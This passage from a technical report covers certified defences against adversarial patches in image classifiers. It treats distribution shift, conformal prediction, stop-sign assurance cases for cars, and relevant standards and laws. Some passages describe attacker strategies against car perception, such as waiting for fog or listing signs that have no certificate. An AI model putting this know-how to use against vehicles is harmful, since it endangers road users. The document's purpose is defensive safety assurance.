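c(x, y) = 1 if every two-mask copy of x has the label y, and 0 otherwise.

The average of c over a collection is its certified accuracy.

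The simplest measure of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments give to any set of labelled images. The images that a model is certified to label correctly are one such set, so certified accuracy falls by at most this distance. PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the picture. In an environment at a distance of 0.10 from ImageNet, it would certify at least 52.1% of images, and no patch of that size could make it mislabel those images.

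The Hellinger bound applies in the same way to certified accuracy if an image without a certificate counts as an error. At a Hellinger distance of 0.1, a certified accuracy of 62.1% falls to no less than 48.1%. The 62.1% figure is an estimate, but its sampling error is only about 0.4 points because the ImageNet test set has 50,000 images.

These guarantees are uninformative for most changes to the images themselves. If every picture is foggy, hardly any of them could have occurred in the clear test set, so the total variation and Hellinger distances are close to 1 and the bounds allow certified accuracy to fall to zero. A date stamp in the corner of every photograph would have the same effect, although it might barely change the model's predictions. Both distances depend on how many images are new, but not on how similar those images are to the old ones. The bounds are informative when only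 a minority of images come from a new environment, for example after a fleet operator fits new cameras to 10% of its cars.

Kumar and colleagues' theorem takes similarity into account. To use it, the defence would apply one random colour shift to each incoming image and run PatchCleanser on the result. Let C be the share of test images that get a certificate after such a shift. If the colours in the new environment move by e on average, at least

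C − erf(e / (2√2 σ))

of the new images will get a certificate too. The theorem limits how many certificates the colour shift can remove, and each remaining certificate rules out every patch, even for an attacker who knows which random shift the defence will use. C has to come from a new measurement, because the 62.1% refers to images without random colours. If C were 55%, with σ at 0.8 and e at 0.2, the guarantee would be about 45%.

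However, this fails with the colour shift as Kumar and colleagues define it. PatchCleanser's proof requires the patched and unpatched images to be identical outside the patch when the masks are applied. The colour shift divides every value by the image's largest value, which can be inside the patch, so the patch can change the pixels outside it. Suppose a street scene has red values up to 0.3 and blue values up to 1, and the random shift doubles the red. The largest value is still 1, so the division changes nothing. If the attacker adds a pure red sticker, its red doubles to 2, and the division halves every value in the rest of the picture, which masking the sticker can't undo.

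Changing the order of the steps fixes this. The defence can multiply the three colour channels by the random numbers, let values go above 1, and apply the masks before dividing. The classifier can then divide each masked copy by its largest visible value. Each pixel's new colour depends only on its old colour and the random numbers, so the patch stays inside its borders until a mask covers it. Two random shifts in a row still combine into a single shift, as the theorem requires. The repaired version still assumes that the new environment multiplies colours exactly, which is not quite true of a camera that cuts off bright values at the top of its range.

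### What has to be true of the shift

All these proofs need conditions that a real change may not meet. Kumar and colleagues' theorem requires both images in a pair to have the same label. A hue shift doesn't change the correct label on CIFAR-10, which has classes such as ships and frogs, but it can turn a red traffic light green. A defence that gives the same answer whatever the hue can't tell a red light from a green one, so its guarantee would be worthless for that task.

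The theorem also covers only the stated kind of change. The distance between two images is infinite if no colour shift turns one into the other. The theorem therefore doesn't cover fog, rain or a new camera angle, and Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work. If the definition is taken literally, even two photographs of the same sign are infinitely far apart, because camera noise differs from shot to shot. Anyone applying the theorem has to treat such differences as harmless or allow for them separately.

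Total variation and Hellinger distance avoid both problems because they cover any change in the data, including label changes. But using them still requires knowing how large the distance is.

### Allowing for shift with a longer list of labels

A model can be about equally confident in the right label in two environments that have no images in common. Conformal prediction uses this by working with the model's confidence instead of the images. It returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set usually contains the right one.

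In August 2026, Long, Zhao and colleagues tested conformal prediction on ImageNet-C in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They gave each of 1,000 clean photographs a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true label. They then chose a threshold that was higher than about 90% of the scores. For a new photograph, the method returns the set of labels whose scores would be below the threshold. If the new photographs come from the same source as the original 1,000, about 90% of these sets contain the right label.

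To allow for a shift, the researchers assumed that every score might move by up to 0.002 and that 2% of scores might move by any amount. The second allowance is a total variation distance between scores rather than images. They also wanted the 90% to hold for at least nine out of ten random choices of the 1,000 photographs, which requires a further 3.4 percentage points. They therefore had to set the threshold above 90 + 2 + 3.4 = 95.4% of the scores and then raise it by 0.002.

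The table shows the results for the weakest level of motion blur. The last row uses distributionally robust optimisation, which accounts for the worst environment within a given distance. It raises the threshold by a fixed amount instead of using the 3.4-point margin.

| Method | Sets with the right label | Trials that reached 90% | Typical number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for shift | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 |
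| Allowance for shift only | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 |
| Allowance and sampling margin | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 |
| Robust optimisation | 96.7% | 98.0% | 10.7 |

In 34% of trials, robust optimisation returned all 1,000 labels for every picture, so its sets always included the right label but were useless. The method with the sampling margin met its target at the two weakest levels of each kind of damage tested (noise, motion blur and fog), but increasingly failed at higher levels. The scores had moved further there than the researchers had allowed for, so these failures don't contradict the proof. Without any allowance, the share of sets with the right label fell from 87% to 50% as pixel noise increased.

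Long and colleagues chose the two allowances so that the simpler method would reach 90% at the weakest level of damage. They could do this only because they had labelled images from the new environment. The experiment therefore shows that the formula works when given a suitable size for the shift. The researchers describe estimating that size from data, and allowing for errors in the estimate, as an open problem.

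The guarantee is also weaker than certified accuracy because it applies to a set of labels rather than a single one. A set of seven labels may include both "stop" and "yield", which leaves a car with no clear instruction. An adversarial patch can also change the model's probabilities enough to exclude the correct label from the set.

### Can deployment data show how large the shift is?

Unlabelled images from the new environment are usually plentiful, but it is hard to use them to set an upper limit on the distance. Two samples of photographs from the same street share no images, so comparing them directly would give a distance of 1 even if nothing had changed. Weber and colleagues note that estimating the Hellinger distance for realistic data is still largely an open problem.

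An easy way to get a lower limit on the total variation distance between old and new images is to train a second classifier to tell them apart and test it on an equal mixture. If the classifier is right in a share s of cases, the distance is at least 2s − 1, so a share of 75% means a distance of at least 0.5. This test can show that the shift is too large for a bound to be useful, but not that the shift is small, because a better classifier might find a difference that this one missed.

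Paired photographs can be used to estimate the size of a narrow change, such as a new camera. Before replacing the old camera, an operator could photograph several hundred scenes with both cameras, calculate the colour shift for each pair, and average the results. This would give an estimate of e for Kumar and colleagues' theorem, with a margin for sampling error. The method works only if the same scene is available under both conditions, and the estimate covers only the change of camera, not seasonal changes while it is in use.

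A description of the new environment, such as "another city", is not enough to judge the size of a shift, because a subtle change can do more harm than an obvious one. Long and colleagues also tested a simple method that predicts a vehicle's position six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and direction. Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly affected its errors. But a safety margin set using vehicles that drove straight covered only 66.9% of cases, instead of 90%, when applied to turning vehicles.

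Labelled images from the new environment make it unnecessary to estimate a distance, because certified accuracy can be measured on them directly. A random sample of 1,000 labelled November photographs would measure the plant app's certified accuracy to within about 3 percentage points, whereas the total variation bound lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 10 points for a distance of only 0.10. The bounds are most useful before such photographs exist.

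Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many labelled examples a guarantee of this kind needs. Suppose a developer wants to prove, with 95% confidence, that a model's error rate is at most 10%, and the true rate is 5%. The developer needs 179 examples to have an 80% chance of proving it. Separate guarantees for 50 groups, such as 50 types of sign, require 450 examples per group. If the true rate is 9% instead, each group needs 13,407 examples because the rate is so close to the 10% limit. The same arithmetic applies to certified accuracy if an image without a certificate counts as an error, so a developer who sets the target just below the measured accuracy will need a very large sample.

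Even a large sample describes only the conditions in which it was collected. Photographs from a mild November don't show how the app will perform in snow. The developer has to keep sampling or limit the claim to the conditions covered so far.

### How an attacker's choice differs from the weather

Natural changes don't target a model's weaknesses. Suppose the new cameras on 10% of a fleet's cars produce pictures that PatchCleanser can never certify. If those pictures replace old ones at random, certified accuracy falls from 62.1% to 0.9 × 62.1% = 55.9%. An attacker who could choose which pictures to replace would replace only certified ones, reducing certified accuracy to 52.1%. The total variation bound allows for this worst case, so it can look pessimistic for natural shifts.

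Kumar and colleagues' theorem also holds when an attacker leaves the difficult images alone and changes only those on which the model is easy to fool, as long as the average change across all images stays within a set limit. They demonstrated this for small changes to all the pixels. If the defence adds noise with σ = 0.5 and the attacker moves images by 0.25 on average, accuracy falls by at most 19.7 percentage points. Certifying a whole collection this way takes roughly as many runs of the network as certifying a single image with ordinary smoothing.

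Limiting an attacker's average change across pictures gives little protection against patches. A 32-pixel patch can change a picture by up to 55.4, so an attacker limited to an average of 0.25 could put such a patch on one picture in 222. If every patch worked, accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point, but each car that met a patched sign would misread it.

An attacker can also choose the conditions. Suppose a defence certifies 62% of signs in clear weather and 20% in fog, and fog occurs on 5% of days. Certified accuracy over the year is about 60%, but an attacker can wait for fog and then target one of the 80% of signs that have no certificate. This can't be predicted from data collected before the attack, because that data records how often each kind of image occurs naturally. To protect a particular junction, a road authority would need certificates for photographs of the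 signs there, taken in each kind of weather in which cars have to read them.

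## Which assurance claims can this evidence support?

A patch certificate supports a claim about a share of images, under conditions that are easy to lose when someone quotes only the percentage. With the conditions included, PatchCleanser's original ImageNet result supports this claim:

For 62.1% (±0.4 percentage points) of images from the same source as ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, PatchCleanser with this vision transformer and these 36 masks picks the correct label out of 1,000. It does so whatever an attacker puts in one upright square of up to 32 by 32 pixels, anywhere in the 224 by 224 image. This holds if all other pixels reach the masks unchanged and the software always gives identical inputs the same label.

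For the 50,000 tested photographs, the 62.1% is an exact count. The margin is for extending it to other images from the same source, at 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(0.621 × 0.379 / 50,000) = 0.004.

Any change to the conditions requires a new measurement. The same defence certified 61.1% with a transformer pretrained on fewer photographs, a difference larger than the sampling margin. The ImageNet tests let the attacker alter the image only after resizing, so a claim about a real sticker needs separate evidence about the camera and its processing.

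For the margin to hold, Priye and colleagues require developers to fix the model's scoring rule, the groups they will report on and the source of the examples before drawing a fresh sample. Public test sets don't quite meet this requirement, because researchers compare many versions of a defence on the same photographs and publish the best. If someone tried 20 equally good versions, the highest score could be about 0.4 points too high with 50,000 images and about 4 points too high with 500.

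Priye and colleagues use exact binomial limits for small samples. Suppose a road authority has 100 labelled pictures of signs and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that at least half of all such pictures would get a certificate. At least 59 of the 100 must get one, because if the true share were half, that would happen only 4.4% of the time.

### From a share of images to one image

The 62.1% is the chance that a randomly chosen image is certified when nothing is known about its content. Knowing what the image shows can change that chance greatly, since PatchCleanser certified every hamster image but very few images of Appenzellers.

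The HiCert experiments showed that the predicted label for an unpatched image is more likely to be right when the model gives the image's masked copies the same label. But an attacker may have designed a patch that makes the model give those copies the same wrong label. Even MRCert's certificates for unlabelled inputs don't prove that the predicted label is right.

### From frames to a road sign

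A car captures many frames of each sign, so a safety requirement for its whole approach to the sign has to be turned into one for single frames. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, does this for a component that detects stop signs. An analysis of the vehicle first sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The designers then work out how many correct frames the car needs per sign and how early it needs them. One resulting requirement is that the component must correctly detect the stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres.

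Two very different components could meet that requirement with a score of 95%. One misses 1 frame in 20 at random, so the chance that it misses ten in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion. The other reads 95 out of 100 signs in every frame but never detects the remaining five, so a car using it could run five stop signs in every 100.

Errors in consecutive frames are likely to be partly correlated, because the sign, the light and any sticker barely change from one frame to the next. Multiplying error rates as if the frames were independent can therefore make a dangerous component look safe.

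Hawkins allows a false stop sign detection in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that could still mean one about every three seconds, so the car has to detect the sign in several frames before it brakes. This filters out scattered errors, but not errors caused by a poster that looks like a stop sign in every frame.

Certified accuracy for single frames also gives only a loose limit for approaches. Let c be the share of frames with a certificate, N the number of frames in each approach, and k the number of correct frames the car needs. An approach that falls short can still contain up to k − 1 certified frames, so the share of approaches with enough of them may be as low as

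(Nc − k + 1) / (N − k + 1).

If c is 60%, N is 10 and k is 5, this gives 33%. Treating the frames as independent would give 83%.

Developers can get a better figure by recording whole approaches and counting the certified frames in each. If a recorded approach has at least k certified frames, the model will classify at least k frames of that recording correctly under any allowed patch, even one that changes from frame to frame. This guarantee doesn't assume that frames are independent. The sampling margin depends on the number of approaches. With 200 approaches of 50 frames each and a result of 60%, it is about 7 percentage points, whereas treating all 10,000 frames as independent would suggest 1 point.

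### Braking for a stop sign

Even a correct label is useful only if it arrives in time. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 32 metres to stop, and a half-second delay in the software and brakes adds 7 metres. If the car can first read the sign at 80 metres, it has to recognise it within the next 41 metres, or about 3 seconds.

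In the original tests, PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds per clean image on one GPU, so it could classify four frames before the car passed the sign. An attacker who forces it to classify all 666 masked copies could delay the answer by about 11 seconds, until after the car has passed the sign. Challenger masking needs at most 71 runs of the network, or about 1.2 seconds, so it could classify two frames in time. Newer processors are faster, but developers would have to measure these times on the hardware in the car.

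A certified warning can also arrive too late. If the car hands control to a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react, it travels 35 metres before gentle braking begins. The warning therefore has to come at least 67 metres from the sign, less than a second after the sign becomes readable. Slowing the car automatically would leave more time.

The effect of a warning or a second sensor on safety depends on how their weaknesses overlap. As an example with hypothetical figures, suppose recordings show that a recovery defence certifies enough frames at 60% of stop signs, and that a detection defence guarantees a correct label or a timely warning at 75%. Suppose too that the car's response to a warning fails at 10% of signs, for instance because traffic is close behind. The second sensor is a satellite receiver with a map that includes 95% of stop signs, and the car stops if either the camera or the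 map indicates one.

| Design | Signs where a patch might still cause a missed stop, at most | The same share if weaknesses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Camera without a defence | 100% | 100% |
| Certified recovery | 40% | 40% |
| Certified warning | 35% | 32.5% |
| Certified recovery and map | 5% | 2% |
| Certified warning and map | 5% | 1.6% |

The signs missing from the map may be the same ones the camera can't certify, so the 5% limit comes from the map alone. This overlap is plausible for temporary signs at roadworks, which are new to the map and may also be dirty or partly hidden. To claim 2%, the developer has to count the signs where both the map and the camera fail. An attacker who knows the system can look for those signs, so neither percentage limits how often an attack on a chosen sign succeeds.

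False alarms create a risk even without an attack. The simple agreement check flags 24% of clean ImageNet pictures. A car that slowed for that share of frames would brake constantly, and Hawkins notes that unexpected stops increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

### An assurance case for the stop sign

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Here the top claim could be that, on mapped city roads at up to 50 km/h, one sticker up to 11 cm wide won't make a particular car model run a 75 cm stop sign, except at a stated, acceptably small share of signs. This top claim depends on all six of the claims below.

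| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: attackers use one sticker of at most 11 cm | records of stickers and damage on real signs | attackers can use larger stickers, several stickers or other methods |
| Recognition: enough frames resist every such sticker | certificates for labelled recordings of whole approaches | the best German road-sign result, 60.0%, counts single images |
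| Shift: the recordings match the roads and weather in use | fresh labelled samples from each region and season | an attacker can wait for conditions with few certificates |
| Implementation: the car runs the certified model and applies the masks correctly | certificates recomputed on the car's own processor, and tests of the camera | automatic exposure and unknown camera processing |
| Response: the car stops in time after a correct label or a warning | track tests, braking calculations and measured delays | an attacker may slow the defence |
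| Monitoring: the operator notices when one of the other claims stops being true | field data and incident reports | a stable wrong label causes no alarm |

A certificate can prove only the part of this case that concerns recognition on the recorded approaches. The claims in the other rows rely on measurement, testing or judgement. The threat-model claim is the weakest because an attacker can print a sticker wider than 11 cm.

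An operator can partly monitor certified accuracy without labeled images. PatchCleanser can certify an image only if the model predicts the same label for all its two-mask copies, so certified accuracy can't be higher than the share of images that meet this condition. If 45% of a random sample of camera images meet it, certified accuracy on that sample is at most 45%. A high share doesn't show that certified accuracy is high, because the model may predict the same wrong label for every copy of an image.

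Hawkins builds a fuller case for ordinary driving, arguing from safety requirements through data and training to verification. The robustness requirement covers rain, fog, glare, brightness, damage and signs up to 50% hidden, but omits deliberate attacks. A branch that hides half a sign is an easier problem than a patch of the same size, because nobody chose its pixels to mislead the model. A developer could also require that a stated share of recorded approaches contain at least k frames with patch certificates.

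Existing certificates for object detectors would not meet all of Hawkins's requirements. The component has to place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, so that it is clear which road the sign applies to. ObjectSeeker's usual certificate guarantees only that a predicted box overlaps at least part of the sign in the image.

Hawkins's assurance case uses a method called DeepCert to test and formally verify how the model performs in haze, which stands in for fog. The selected model met its required average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

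### What standards and laws ask for

None of the main standards and rules requires a patch certificate, but several leave room for formal proofs as evidence.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is the most directly relevant source. Its second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes a method for applying formal proofs to neural networks. ISO/IEC distinguish demonstrating robustness, for which statistics can be enough, from proving it, which needs formal analysis. They say formal methods complement other methods. To use them, a developer defines a model of the system, states a requirement mathematically, and runs a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

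A PatchCleanser certificate is a local guarantee for a single test image. ISO/IEC caution that such guarantees do not extend to other samples, and they require a claim of stability to specify the inputs it covers, the possible outputs and the property expected to hold. A developer can specify the inputs by naming one photograph and all its allowed patched versions. Quoting a certified accuracy as if it covered every road does not meet the requirement.

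For cars, Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. The specification helps developers build an assurance argument for their own project, and includes guidance on types of evidence, numerical targets and regular re-evaluation after release. A patch certificate could be part of such an argument. ISO did not set detailed requirements for products or processes because it considered the uses of AI too varied and the technology too fast-moving. It has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

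Aviation guidance is more specific about formal methods. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to verify a model's robustness in adverse conditions. These include snow, fog, inputs from outside the intended conditions, and "adversarial" cases that the requirements don't anticipate. EASA considers formal methods promising for this but limited to local evaluations for now. It suggests using them to find harmful inputs, which developers can then add to the training data.

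EASA expects to rely on formal methods more for checking that a model keeps its properties when engineers convert it for the aircraft's hardware. Cars have the same problem. If engineers compress a network or reduce the precision of its numbers, certificates for the original don't apply to the new version. If they recompute the certificates with the final model on the target processor, they don't need to prove that the two versions behave alike.

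Binding rules for AI in aviation are still in preparation. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the rules for particular fields of aviation. EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

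Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model fail. It lists technical redundancy and backup plans as ways to achieve robustness but doesn't mention formal proofs. A developer could offer a certificate as evidence, but it wouldn't by itself establish compliance.

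For cars covered by EU type approval, the Act amends the vehicle laws instead of applying Article 15 directly. The European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for safety-related AI in vehicles. The Act treats aviation the same way. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in regulated products, but carmakers' duties will depend on when the Commission changes the vehicle rules.

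*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025) is a voluntary guide from the US national standards agency. It classifies attacks and defences but sets no approval test. It discusses randomized smoothing and formal verification as defences against altered inputs, along with their limits, such as the difficulty of verifying large networks.

### Should proofs anchor the argument?

The case for proofs is that testing can't predict what a better attacker will do. Researchers have broken many defences that had passed their inventors' own tests. Certified robustness, as Xiang and colleagues define it, covers every adaptive attack within the threat model.

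A proof also makes disagreement more manageable, because a reviewer no longer has to wonder whether somebody will invent a better patch. The reviewer can instead ask how large stickers are, what the camera does to the pixels and whether the car runs the certified model, all of which engineers can investigate.

In *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance*, EASA and Collins Aerospace (2023) support a larger role for formal methods in approving machine learning. They tested them on a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. They found that formal and statistical methods could provide concrete evidence of the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs, which would include most image classifiers.

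Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make the strongest sceptical case in *Position*. They object that a certificate measures how far an input is from one with a different label, but doesn't show whether the label is right or whether someone has already attacked the input. They call the likely result "security theater", because people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protection. They also argue that certificates can help an attacker by showing where attacks can't succeed, and so where to look instead.

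Cullen and colleagues write mainly about small changes to the whole image, and not all their objections apply equally to patches. They accept that a certified label can't change if attackers stay within the certified limits. MRCert relies on this guarantee to link a patched input's label to the clean input's label, but the guarantee doesn't help against a poster that covers the whole sign.

The concern about helping attackers is stronger for patches. Someone who knows the model can photograph signs, run PatchCleanser's check on them and list the ones without certificates. Keeping the certificates secret would slow an outsider, but the proofs are meant to hold against an attacker who already has the model.

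The claim that guarantees make people complacent is harder to assess. Cullen and colleagues support it by comparison with data privacy, where companies can use formal guarantees as advertising, but they don't measure whether engineers with a certificate do less testing. They accept the counterargument that even a partial guarantee improves security, but expect the false confidence to outweigh that benefit.

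Evidence also supports testing and redundancy. Most of the patches that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars failed, although those cars are not publicly known to have had certified defences. In the stop-sign example, adding a map lowers the guaranteed limit from 40% to 5% without any improvement in the camera. A map also protects against posters, misleading text and lights that dazzle the camera, which a patch certificate does not cover.

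A proof matters more when no second source of information is available. EASA (2026) takes a similar view of AI tools used by aviation organisations. A tool may not need formal approval if people fully and independently check its output, but if they rely on it without such checks, it should meet a standard that matches the risk. By the same logic, a patch certificate adds little at a permanent stop sign already on the car's map. It matters most at a temporary sign that only the camera can read, provided the developer has shown that the camera's readings of similar signs can be certified.
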